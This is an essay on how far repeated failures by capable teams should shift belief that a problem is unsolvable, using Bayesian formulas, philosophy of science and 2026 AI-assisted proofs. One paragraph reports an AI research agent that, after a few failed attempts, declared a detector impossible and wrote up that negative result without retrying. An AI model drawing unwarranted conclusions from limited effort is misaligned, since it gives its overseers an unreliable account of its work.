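# What repeated failure by well-resourced teams tells us about whether a problem is solvable

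## What it means to call a problem unsolvable

Some problems stay open after many capable and well-funded people have tried to solve them. Mathematicians have tried for more than a century to prove some conjectures, and software companies have worked for decades to block spam. Anyone deciding whether to keep trying, such as a funder, a research lab or a student choosing a thesis, has to judge what those failures mean. They could mean that no solution exists, that a solution costs too much to find, or that everyone has tried similar approaches.

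When many able people have failed to solve a problem, pessimists usually conclude that it must be close to impossible. Optimists usually reply that every solved problem once had the same record, so the record means very little. Views close to these appeared on one web page on 3 December 2026, in an argument over P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can always quickly find a solution if it can quickly check one. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that the answer is surely no, and that no proof will come "in my lifetime by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of, and Fortnow sees no good way to do that. A reader signing as Patrick replied that someone a few hundred years ago could have said the same about the Kepler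 conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. That proof had to account for every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually found it using techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed the problem.

Two results from November 2026 illustrate the difference between an unsolved problem and an unsolvable one. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI models to prove the hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Four days later, OpenAI proved that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Researchers had been lowering that exponent since the late 1960s, and in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that its true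 value was 2. A few years earlier, the two problems had looked much alike, since decades of work by strong researchers had produced only partial results on each. But the Riemann hypothesis could be proved, whereas no multiplication method with exponent 2 exists.

### Four different claims

Part of the trouble is the word "unsolvable", which covers at least four claims.

A problem is *impossible* if no solution exists under the stated requirements, which one can in principle prove. Suppose a cyclist in Pittsburgh wants to leave home, ride across each of the city's 22 river bridges exactly once, and end up back home. Quanta Magazine's *When Math Gets Impossibly Hard* explains why this is impossible, using an argument that Leonhard Euler devised for the bridges of Königsberg. Each visit to a piece of land uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so every piece of land needs an even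 number of them. Herrs Island has three, so the cyclist can't complete the route even with more practice or a better map.

A problem is *fundamentally hard* if solutions exist but every one of them would take far more effort or computing than anyone could realistically manage. Take a bicycle lock with thirty dials of ten digits each. One setting opens it, but there are 10^30 settings, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second could need about two thousand times the present age of the universe to find the right one. A purer case is the 10^10^10th digit of pi, which the mathematician Terence Tao mentions as the sort of open problem anyone can generate at will (Tao 2026). The digit has a definite value, and standard ways of computing pi would reach it on a machine that could run long enough. The weak point in claims of this kind is that they cover every possible solution, and we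 can rarely be sure that no shortcut exists. A thief who can feel the dials click, for example, doesn't need to try all the settings.

A problem is *beyond current methods* if it could be solved with realistic resources but no known approach reaches the solution. In 1900 nobody could get a decent weather forecast for three days ahead, however many clever people they asked. Forecasters needed satellites and computers, and now anyone can get that forecast free. A recent case from mathematics concerns the number of colours needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the number lay between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with an arrangement of 1,581 points. OpenAI's system ruled out five in 2026 by an entirely different route, using a restricted type of colouring that others had studied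 but not used in this way. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had first assumed that the system searched cleverly for a bigger arrangement. Searching for bigger arrangements might have gone on failing for a long time.

The last claim is that a problem is *managed*, meaning that it persists but people hold its damage at a level they accept. Gardeners never get rid of weeds for good, for example, but many keep them sparse enough to do little harm. This claim is about damage, while the other three are about solutions, so it can be true alongside any of them.

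### What counts as failure

Whether a team failed depends on what it had to achieve. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can divide every angle into exactly three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Many angles, including the right angle, can be trisected with those tools, and a carpenter with a protractor can trisect any angle closely enough to build a staircase. The 2,000 years of failure before Wantzel have no bearing on these easier versions of the problem.

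Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for solving every instance of it would give fast methods for all the problems in NP, the class whose answers a computer can quickly check. Planning the shortest tour through a list of cities is NP-hard, but Kun (2017) points out in *np hard does not mean hard* that it also has practical algorithms that people use. Nobody has a fast method for every list of cities, and delivery companies can manage without one. Fortnow argues on Computational Complexity that even if P, the class of problems a computer can quickly solve, were proved different from NP, software could still cope with the cases people care about. A proof that the two are equal might supply only an algorithm too slow to use. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha says in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) that if P were proved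 equal to NP, almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

A team might face at least three standards: solving every case, solving most cases, or keeping the damage tolerable. An email filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 junk messages fails the first standard, but its users may consider the problem solved.

In security, what a failure shows also depends on who failed, because attackers and defenders work on opposite problems. Thirty years of failed attempts to break a cipher are evidence that it is secure, whereas thirty broken defences are a reason to doubt the next one. A claim that a system is secure covers all possible attacks, so one working attack refutes it, but even a thousand failed attacks don't prove it. The known record may also be missing a successful attack. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, called the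 Vigenère cipher "unbreakable" in 1868, after more than three centuries of unsuccessful attempts. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), a German infantry officer had published a way to break it five years earlier.

Four cases will test these distinctions. Cryptographers trust their codes largely because skilled attackers have tried to break them and failed. Adversarial examples are inputs slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong, and attackers have broken many of the proposed defences. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and developers are still patching against them. Spam, or unwanted bulk email, has never gone away, though filters keep most of it out of people's inboxes.

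### How evidence changes the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form it uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a strong team is about to spend five years on a problem, and an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that a solution is within reach of present methods. The odds that it is out of reach are then 1 to 4. The observer also gives the team a 50% chance of finding a solution if it is within reach, and no chance otherwise. The team fails. Failure was certain if the solution was out of reach and 50% likely if it wasn't, so the Bayes factor is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The odds become 2 to 4, or 1 to 2, and the chance that the solution is out of reach rises from 20% to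 33%. Longer runs of failures need a little more care.

"Out of reach" lumps several of the earlier claims together, and separating them is instructive. Here the observer has split the 20% three ways.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance that the team fails | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 5% | 100% | 8% |
| Fundamentally hard | 5% | 100% | 8% |
| Beyond current methods | 10% | 100% | 17% |
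| Within reach | 80% | 50% | 67% |

The team's failure made all three kinds of "out of reach" more likely by the same factor. "Beyond current methods" was twice as likely as "impossible" before the team started, and it still is. Anyone who concludes from this failure that the problem is impossible needs further evidence, because the failure gave no reason to prefer that explanation to the other two.

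Other evidence can distinguish between the senses of "unsolvable". If later teams bring new methods and also fail, the problem is somewhat more likely to be impossible than just beyond current methods, since new methods should have had some chance. If teams solve small versions of a problem but the effort rises steeply with size, that is consistent with a fundamentally hard problem. For example, a patient person can try every combination on a lock with three ten-digit dials in under an hour, but each added dial multiplies the time by ten. Failure to eliminate a problem is almost no evidence about whether it can be managed, which is better judged by how much damage it does from year to year.

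In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports having been 97% confident that P differs from NP. That confidence fell to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow certain NP problems must be. It rose to 96% when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In odds, Aaronson went from about 32 to 1 to 19 to 1, then to 24 to 1. Aaronson therefore treated these major results as weak evidence, with the refutation only about 1.7 times likelier if P equals NP and the new proof only about 1.26 times likelier if they differ.

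Researchers have failed at P versus NP in two ways that are easy to confuse. They haven't found a fast algorithm for the hardest NP problems, which supports the view that none exists. They also haven't proved that none exists, which is evidence about how hard the proof is, but much weaker evidence about which answer is right.

The rule needs starting odds, which usually come from a *base rate*: the share of comparable problems that people solved within a given time. The past problems chosen for comparison are the *reference class*, and people can disagree most about which ones to choose. Patrick compared P versus NP with problems that once seemed intractable, such as Kepler's. Someone who shares Fortnow's view might insist on a narrower class with a much less encouraging history, made up of statements that every algorithm of some broad kind must fail. Even that class is changing. It now includes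 the proof that matrix multiplication needs more than about n² steps, and Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Base rates also become outdated. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, recounts telling Fortnow on 1 September 2026 that a post about AI and mathematics could wait until AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. Fortnow thought that "might not be for a while", and Gasarch agreed. A week later, OpenAI announced a solution to one. Within a few months, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, wrote of dozens of open problems solved by AI or with heavy help from it. The raw counts also need checking. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, where 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved" between the start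 of 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier without anyone noticing.

### Does failure explain difficulty or only record it?

Some people want an explanation of why a problem is hard, beyond the evidence that repeated attempts have failed. *Why are some problems Super Hard?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, began with a complaint about P versus NP and the Collatz conjecture. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. It is still open, according to ProofAtlas, a site for machine-checked mathematics. Experts regard both problems as far beyond anyone's present ability. The person who started the discussion argued that if the experts are right, there should be a decisive argument for why, and there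 doesn't seem to be one. The failure of many smart people doesn't explain the difficulty, and citing it may be circular if "hard" just means that people have tried and failed. A proper explanation would define a generous boundary around everything mathematicians can now prove, then show that the problem lies outside it.

The replies proposed causes, but they were defending different claims from the list of four. One participant noted that every formal system has Collatz-like problems it cannot settle, so Collatz might have no proof from the usual axioms. That would make the problem impossible, at least under those axioms. Another said that complexity theory lacks good techniques, and compared work on P versus NP to climbing Everest with fifteenth-century equipment. On that view, the problem is beyond current methods.

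The most developed reply explained difficulty by the length of the shortest solution. Let L be the number of existing concepts that solution has to combine, and M the number a person can hold in mind at once. If L is larger than M, somebody has to group the concepts into bigger ones before anyone can think of the solution. The number of rounds of grouping is the base-M logarithm of L, rounded up, minus one. For example, if the solution combines twenty concepts and a person can hold five in mind, it takes one round. A super-hard problem needs many rounds. The person who had asked the question objected that this explanation fits any unsolved problem after the fact and doesn't predict which ones will stay unsolved.

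A result from autumn 2026 makes the length account look even weaker, at least as a general explanation. OpenAI's system proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had troubled number theorists for decades, do not exist. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* (2026) reports that the proof ran to eight pages and that Ben Green of Oxford then shortened it to five. Page count is a crude measure of L, since a short proof can rely on deep earlier theorems. Still, generations of specialists missed a five-page argument, and it seems more likely that they searched in the wrong places than that the proof required many concepts they lacked.

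One exchange in the LessWrong discussion gets closest to the root of the dispute. A participant asked whether somebody who had watched a coin land heads 100 times running would claim to know nothing about the next 30 throws. The reply was that many other coins had also landed heads for a long time and then started coming up tails, with no visible pattern. Both have a point. The run of heads is overwhelming evidence of a trick coin, even without a theory of how the trick works, because we know that a fair coin produces 100 heads in a row only about once in 10^30 tries. So a record can be excellent evidence without explaining anything. With an open problem, though, nobody knows how likely it is that all those attempts would have failed even if a solution had been within reach. The record is strong evidence against a solution if that chance is tiny, but very weak evidence if the chance is close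 to one because the attempts were few or resembled each other.

In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) asks whether mathematicians can safely assume that known techniques are not enough to solve a problem if AI works on it for ten years and fails. Gasarch answers "Probably not", because ten years may be too short for AI to connect every part of mathematics with every other, and AI companies may lose interest and stop trying.

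## How far a run of failures should move belief

In the example of the five-year project, one team's failure doubled the odds that a solution was out of reach. Dozens of teams have usually tried and failed to solve a famous open problem. The rule for one failure extends to many, but we need to know how likely each team was to succeed and how much the teams had in common.

### The formula for independent attempts

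In this calculation, "unsolvable" means that none of the attempts on a problem had any chance of working, whether because the problem is impossible, fundamentally hard or beyond current methods. Let p be the probability an observer assigns, before anyone tries, to the problem being unsolvable. Let q be the chance that a single attempt succeeds if the problem is solvable. Suppose n teams try independently and all fail.

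If the problem is unsolvable, the teams were bound to fail. If it is solvable, each team fails with chance 1 − q, so all n fail with chance (1 − q)^n. The observer gives these two cases the weights p and 1 − p, so the total chance of n failures is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n. The unsolvable case contributes p of that total, which gives the new belief:

belief that the problem is unsolvable = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n)

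Suppose an observer starts with a 10% belief that a problem is unsolvable, and fifty teams fail to solve it. If each team had a 5% chance of solving a solvable problem, all fifty would fail at one about 8% of the time, and the observer's belief rises to 59%. If each had a 1% chance, all fifty would fail about 61% of the time, and the belief rises to only 16%.

| Chance of success per attempt (q) | Chance that 50 attempts all fail at a solvable problem | Belief after 50 failures | Failures needed to reach 50% |
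|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 96% | 21 |
| 5% | 8% | 59% | 43 |
| 1% | 61% | 16% | 219 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 10.5% | about 2,200 |

A quick way to judge a run of failures is to work out how many successes we should have expected if the problem were solvable, which is the number of attempts, n, times each attempt's chance of success, q. Fifty attempts with a 5% chance each should have produced 2.5 successes, so seeing none is surprising. If the chance was only 1%, the expected number falls to 0.5, and seeing none is much less surprising. When q is small, the Bayes factor is close to e^(nq), where e is about 2.718. A million failed attempts by amateurs, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of success, would therefore multiply the odds that the problem is unsolvable by only about 1.1.

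Two people can agree on every fact about the record and still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about q. Nobody observes q for an open problem. There have been no successes so far, which is what we would see if q were small and also if no solution existed. We can only borrow a figure from other problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. The rates for the two batches differ by a factor of five, and even a stable average wouldn't tell us the chance for one particular problem.

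### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) argues that a common objection to this kind of reasoning, that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence, is false if taken literally. If an observation is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival, then its absence must be less likely under the first than under the rival. A solution would be evidence that a problem is solvable, so a failed attempt has to be some evidence that it isn't.

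The drop in belief after a failure can be tiny, though. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a problem is solvable and gives an attempt a 1% chance of success if it is. Success would raise the 90% to 100%, while failure lowers it to 89.9%. The rise is much larger than the fall but also much less likely, so the two balance on average.

In Sober's own example, if two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must once have lived, and a fossil of one would support the shared ancestry. Failing to find such a fossil is therefore evidence against shared ancestry. But few animals leave fossils and people dig up only a small share of those, so the failure was likely whether or not the species share an ancestor. On this reading, the saying is a good reminder that absence of evidence is often *weak* evidence.

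Michael Strevens (2009) replied in *Objective Evidence and Absence* that Sober had given up too quickly on the saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. Strevens reads it as a claim about objective evidence, whose strength doesn't depend on anyone's personal guesses. A factory that knows how often its machines break down has an objective basis for estimating the chance of a breakdown. Nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the chance of finding a particular fossil, so failing to find it isn't objective evidence, even if each biologist can use it to adjust a personal belief.

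This objection is stronger for open problems than for fossils. Palaeontologists can at least study how often bones survive in different rocks, but the 5% and 1% in the table are guesses about how good mathematicians or engineers are at something they have never done. The formula determines the direction in which a failure should move belief, but the size of the move depends mostly on the value someone chose for q.

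Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net. If the holes are too wide to hold small fish, a catch without small fish is no evidence about whether the lake contains any. More trips with the same net wouldn't help. The formula above doesn't account for this, because it assumes that every new attempt has a fresh chance of success.

### When every team uses the same approach

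Teams that work on one problem usually read the same papers and train under the same people, and they often try the same thing. Suppose that all of them share one approach, and that if the problem is solvable, this approach can solve it with probability v. If the approach is viable, each team has a chance q of making it work. If it isn't viable, they all fail, however many there are. The chance that every team fails at a solvable problem becomes

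(1 − v) + v(1 − q)^n

As teams are added, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. So the chance that every team fails never drops below 1 − v, and the Bayes factor never exceeds 1 / (1 − v). With v at 50%, the failures can at most double the odds. An observer who starts at 10% can't get above about 18%, however many teams fail.

Counting teams can easily give a badly wrong answer. If q is 5% and v is 50%, each team has a 2.5% overall chance of solving a solvable problem. Treating 500 failures as independent would then give more than 99.99% confidence that the problem is unsolvable. If all 500 teams used the same approach, the correct figure is 18%.

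Failures of different approaches should move belief much more than repeated failures of one approach. Suppose a problem is solvable and each approach to it has an independent 50% chance of being viable. If teams work on each approach long enough that it would have succeeded if viable, each one they try halves the chance that the problem would remain unsolved.

| Independent approaches exhausted | Belief that the problem is unsolvable, starting from 10% |
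|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 99% |

The number of teams still matters somewhat, because it takes many failures to rule out an approach. With q at 5%, fifty failed teams on a single approach raise the belief to 17%, which is almost as high as failures on one approach can take it. The same fifty teams spread over five approaches raise it to 25%, because ten teams aren't enough to rule out an approach. With fifty teams on each of the five, it reaches 71%. Once about fifty teams have failed on one approach, another failure moves the belief much more if it comes from a new approach.

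The weak point of this model is its assumption that the approaches are independent. Approaches that look different may share a premise that nobody thinks to question. Suppose all five depend on one premise, which is sound with probability 80%, and each approach still has the same 50% chance overall. Exhausting all five then brings the belief that the problem is unsolvable to about 35%, compared with 78% if the approaches were independent. The Poincaré conjecture, about when a three-dimensional shape is equivalent to the three-dimensional sphere, may be an example. It went unproved for about a century, until Grigori Perelman proved it in 2003. In Quanta Magazine's *In Mathematics, It Often Takes a Good Map to Find Answers* (2020), Curtis McMullen of Harvard suggests that people had been stuck because they lacked the right conceptual framework, which William Thurston supplied in the early 1980s.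 If so, many of the earlier failures had the same cause.

Repeated attempts by the same person are an even clearer case of attempts that aren't independent. In 2007, the mathematician Yitang Zhang posted a claimed proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist, which experts judged incomplete at best. *No Landau-Siegel zeros?* describes how Zhang later posted a 110-page paper that claimed a complete proof with the same strategy. Whether or not the second attempt succeeded, it shouldn't count as a test of a new strategy.

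AI systems can also make this inference too quickly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent trying to build a detector. When its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper on the negative result. It could have launched fresh copies with no knowledge of the failed approaches, but it didn't use them to start again. The experimenters required a final paper and gave the agent no way to decline, which may have pushed it towards that conclusion. Still, a few failures on one line of attack could justify only a small change in belief.

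A failure is more informative if the people involved find out why it happened. James Maynard of Oxford told Quanta Magazine that he often spends Friday afternoons on famous problems, with little hope of solving them, to understand where plausible techniques fail. If someone shows that a technique fails for a structural reason, no other team needs to try it.

### Two proofs that specialists missed

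If specialists often try the same approaches, we should sometimes find that they failed for decades to solve a problem even though the tools to solve it were available. Number theory has two well-documented examples.

The first is the Schinzel–Zassenhaus conjecture, which concerns the roots of polynomials, the values at which they equal zero. It covers polynomials that have whole-number coefficients and a leading coefficient of 1 and can't be factored into smaller ones. When the roots are plotted as points on a plane, those of one special family, the cyclotomic polynomials, all lie on a circle of radius 1. In 1965 Andrzej Schinzel and Hans Zassenhaus conjectured that every other such polynomial has a root outside that circle, at a distance of at least a fixed constant divided by the polynomial's degree (its highest power).

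Schinzel and Zassenhaus could prove only a far smaller distance than they conjectured, 1/4^d for a polynomial of degree d. Others improved on this over the next three decades without reaching the conjectured distance. In *A proof of the Schinzel-Zassenhaus conjecture on polynomials*, Dimitrov (2019) then proved that some root has size at least 2^(1/(4d)), which puts it outside the unit circle by at least about 0.17/d. For degree 23, that is at least about 0.0075, compared with about 10^−14 for the original bound.

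Dimitrov first supposes that all the roots are closer to the circle than that. He then multiplies together expressions built from the squares and fourth powers of the roots, takes the square root of the product, and expands it as a power series, which is like a polynomial with infinitely many terms. All the coefficients are whole numbers because of a fact about remainders on division by 4, which Smyth and Arnold had proved independently. Bertrandias had shown, building on work by Carlson and Pólya, that a power series with whole-number coefficients must equal one polynomial divided by another if the points where it breaks down fit into a small enough region. Roots so close to the circle would make the region small enough. But the square root isn't a ratio of polynomials unless the original polynomial was cyclotomic, so the supposition must be false.

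According to the 2020 article on mathematical maps, many mathematicians had believed that the conjecture would need a new invention. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto says in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematician Measures the Repulsive Force Within Polynomials* (2020) that the technology had existed for at least 40 years. Umberto Zannier of the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa adds that the pieces lay in theories that seemed unrelated to the conjecture. After Dimitrov put them together, Habegger and Schmidt built on his approach for a related family of problems, and *A relative Schinzel–Zassenhaus bound for the polynomial T² − 1* (2026) also builds on it.

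The tools in this proof were old, but the reason to connect them was partly new, so it is too simple to say that anyone could have found the proof in 1980. Dimitrov credits the key idea to a recent paper by Jason Bell, Khoa Nguyen and Zannier on a different question. The square-root trick came in November 2019, while Dimitrov was browsing books and papers on algebraic combinatorics, yet another field.

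The second example is the 2026 proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. A Dirichlet L-function is an infinite sum that mathematicians use to study how primes are distributed among remainders, such as how many end in 1 and how many end in 3. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a value extremely close to 1 at which one of these functions equals zero. Such zeros would weaken estimates throughout number theory.

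The primary source for the eight-page proof is *Uniform exclusion of Landau–Siegel zeros*, an OpenAI manuscript dated 1 October 2026. Ben Green's five-page version is the preprint *On Landau–Siegel zeros*. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) cites both, along with a sketch that Terence Tao posted on 19 October and several other reworkings from the same month. On 20 October, in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), Tao proposed using a related problem to explore such arguments, with AI helping people understand the mathematics.

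*On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist* (Banks, 2026) is the fullest account. OpenAI's manuscript proved that (1 − β) times the logarithm of the conductor is always above some positive constant, but did not compute one. Banks wrote out every step and found that 0.003 works.

1. Each L-function comes with a rule that labels almost every prime +1 or −1. If the function had a zero very close to 1, nearly all primes up to a large bound would get the label −1, in a weighted count. This is a classical inequality, and the only point at which the zero enters the proof.
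2. The proof then takes a large grid of numbers built from two square roots, one of them √2 and the other specific to the L-function. For a prime p labelled −1, raising a grid number to the power p gives nearly the same number with some signs flipped, if we ignore multiples of p.
3. From powers of the grid numbers, the proof builds a single whole number that can't be zero. The sign-flipping makes it divisible by high powers of many primes, so it has to be very large.
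4. A direct estimate shows that it can't be that large. In the main terms, the upper limit is at most 13/16 of the size that the primes would require. The contradiction rules out the zero.

Banks calls the method one "of a kind familiar from transcendence theory", the study of numbers that aren't roots of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) uses even less machinery. Kerr counts more polynomials of a certain kind than there are possible patterns of remainders, so by the pigeonhole principle two of them must have the same pattern. Their difference equals zero at every point of the grid. But a theorem Masser published in 1981 implies that such a polynomial needs a higher degree than this one has.

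Masser's theorem seems to be the newest result that Kerr's version relies on. If so, a short proof was possible with tools that had been in print for 45 years. 新智元 reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London asked why mathematicians had missed it for decades if five pages were enough. His question is more pressing because the two proofs have a similar central argument. Both use facts about remainders to show that certain whole numbers must be large, then compare this with an upper limit on their size.

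Part of the answer may be that a tool can be published without anyone being likely to try it. Suppose a field could draw on 1,000 known techniques from all of mathematics, and a proof needs the right three. There are about 166 million ways to choose three. A hundred specialists who each tested ten combinations a day for a century would get through less than a quarter of them. In practice, people try the combinations that their training makes look promising, and those are much the same for everyone in a field. In the model, v was low for the usual approaches, and adding more specialists of the same kind couldn't raise it.

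Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a similar case in quantum computing. The question was how fast the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. Yuen had proved in 2016 that it falls at least at a moderate rate, but whether it falls exponentially, which is much faster, remained open. Yuen recalls trying the model GPT-5.5 on the problem and seeing little progress. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof. It started where Yuen's paper had stopped and overcame the limits of the paper's strategy with techniques that were probably known to specialists in other areas, such as functional analysis.

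These cases show that specialists can overlook solutions for a long time. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because we learn which old tools would have worked only after a problem is solved. The failures are also a poor guide to which problems are of this kind. In 2020 Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that nobody had proposed even a "semi-plausible" strategy for the Riemann hypothesis, and the article compared hopes of proving it to Leonardo da Vinci's hopes of flying. Six years later, as Aaronson reported, Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove it.

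### Few solutions, or solutions that are hard to find

Philosophers of science have studied a closely related problem. Physicists sometimes defend a theory, such as string theory, by pointing out that nobody has found a satisfactory alternative despite much effort. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger ask whether such a failure can support a theory that nobody has tested directly.

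They show that it can, under certain conditions. The failure to find alternatives makes it more likely that few exist, which in turn makes the theory in hand more likely to be right. The observer must start unsure how many alternatives there are, because someone already certain that there are infinitely many would learn nothing from the failure. The proof also assumes that the number of alternatives is independent of how hard it is to find them.

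A failed search is much weaker evidence that no solution exists if the problem was already thought to be hard. Suppose a physicist gives even odds that a theory has no good alternatives or has several, and thinks it equally likely that theories in this area are easy or hard to find. If alternatives exist, searchers miss them 10% of the time in an easy area and 90% of the time in a hard one. A failed search then raises the physicist's belief that there are no alternatives from 50% to 67%, but it also raises the belief that the area is hard from 50% to 63%. If the physicist had been 90% sure from the start that the area was hard, the failure would have raised the belief that there are no alternatives only to 55%.

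Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger accept that a failed search alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and that it gives strong support only when combined with other evidence about difficulty. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), Dawid had suggested drawing such evidence from related cases, by looking at how earlier theories in the same research tradition fared when they too seemed to have no rivals. If experiments usually confirmed them, that is some reason to think physicists in the tradition are good at finding alternatives when there are any.

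P. Kyle Stanford had already made the case for pessimism in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), arguing that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. If able people usually miss good alternatives, then failure is likely whether or not alternatives exist, and the Bayes factor is close to 1. This objection disputes the numbers to put into the theorem rather than the theorem itself, much as a disagreement over q does for the formula above.

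The same argument works for an open problem if we replace "alternative theories" with "solutions". A problem with no solutions is impossible, while one with a few well-hidden solutions is fundamentally hard or beyond current methods. The Landau–Siegel case fits Stanford's view quite well, because decades of failure turned out to reflect a solution that was hard to find. The case also casts doubt on whether one of the theorem's assumptions holds in mathematics. The number of solutions and their difficulty probably aren't independent, because a problem with many different solutions often has an easy one among them.

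### A bad idea or a hard problem

After a failure, someone working on a problem must also decide whether to continue, try something else or go back to an earlier idea. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this decision mathematically for a single solver with a fixed amount of effort to spend at each moment.

The solver can spend resources at any time to come up with a new approach. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the solver can't tell which by inspecting it. Effort on a flawed approach never succeeds, while effort on a valid one produces a breakthrough at random, at a higher average rate if the problem is easy than if it is hard. The solver doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard. So a period without success may mean that the approach is flawed, or that it is valid and the problem needs more time.

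If the solver knew how hard the problem was, the best policy would be to work on one approach up to a fixed amount of effort, abandon it, start another, and never go back. Failure on a second approach would give the solver no information about the first.

When the problem's difficulty is unknown, failure on the second approach does change the estimated chance that the first is valid. Wu gives an example in which each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and breakthroughs come twice as fast if it is easy. The best policy is to spend 1.06 units of time on the first approach and then the same on a second. Wu's formulas give the following beliefs at the end of each period.

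| | After failure on the first approach | After failure on the second as well |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the problem is hard | 60% | 69% |
| Belief that the first approach is valid | 41% | 43% |
| Expected success rate of the first approach | 0.518 | 0.516 |
| Expected success rate of a new approach | 1.05 | 0.98 |

A second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem the first approach may not have had enough time. Both approaches' expected success rates fall, but the rate for a new approach falls by nearly 7%, while the rate for the first hardly changes. A new approach still looks better per unit of effort, but its advantage is now too small to justify the work of coming up with one straight away. So the solver returns to the first approach and divides time between the first two, and a third becomes worth developing only once both have had more effort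 than the original limit. The limit rises with each new approach.

The result holds only for moderate amounts of failure. If the solver spends 5 units of time on each of the two approaches without success, the belief that the problem is hard drops from 69% back to about 51%, almost where it started. By then, both approaches are almost certainly flawed, and failing with a flawed approach is not evidence about how hard the problem is. As with the 500 teams that shared one approach, past a certain point more failures of the same kind are evidence only that the approach doesn't work.

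Wu concludes that the solver never stops generating new ideas as long as a valid approach eventually solves even a hard problem. After a long failure, the solver decides that all the existing approaches are flawed, which restores the original optimism about the problem and makes another idea worth generating. If "hard" instead means that no approach can ever succeed, the solver stops looking for new ideas after a limited number. Each exhausted approach then changes belief exactly as in the earlier table, where each one halved the chance that a solvable problem would still be unsolved.

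So the advice to keep trying depends on what the solver already assumed about hard problems, and the model can't supply that assumption. The main version also assumes that the validity of each approach is independent of the others, though Wu notes that the model can allow for some correlation. It also assumes that the solver can always find another approach, as promising at the outset as the first, for the same effort. That condition is harder to meet in practice. Specialists on Landau–Siegel zeros had Masser's theorem available from 1981, and it took 45 years for anyone to find the approach that used it.

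## Effort, elapsed time and unknown difficulty

Wu's solver knows how fast breakthroughs would come on an easy problem and on a hard one, but people facing a real open problem usually know much less. They may have no idea whether a solution needs ten more years of work or ten thousand, which makes it hard to judge what to expect from the next decade.

### When the difficulty could be almost anything

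In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple way to estimate the chances of solving a problem. In this model every problem has a difficulty D, measured in money or hours of work. Any effort below D achieves nothing, and an effort of D solves the problem completely. The model is meant for one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, where we don't know the difficulty even to the nearest power of ten. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but we could estimate the cost fairly well.

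Cotton-Barratt offers a test for this kind of ignorance. You pass if, for every amount X, you would put at most a 30% chance on D lying between X and 10X. If your beliefs are spread that widely, a graph of them against the logarithm of D should be fairly flat, and the model treats it as completely flat between a lowest and a highest plausible difficulty. This *log-uniform* distribution makes D as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

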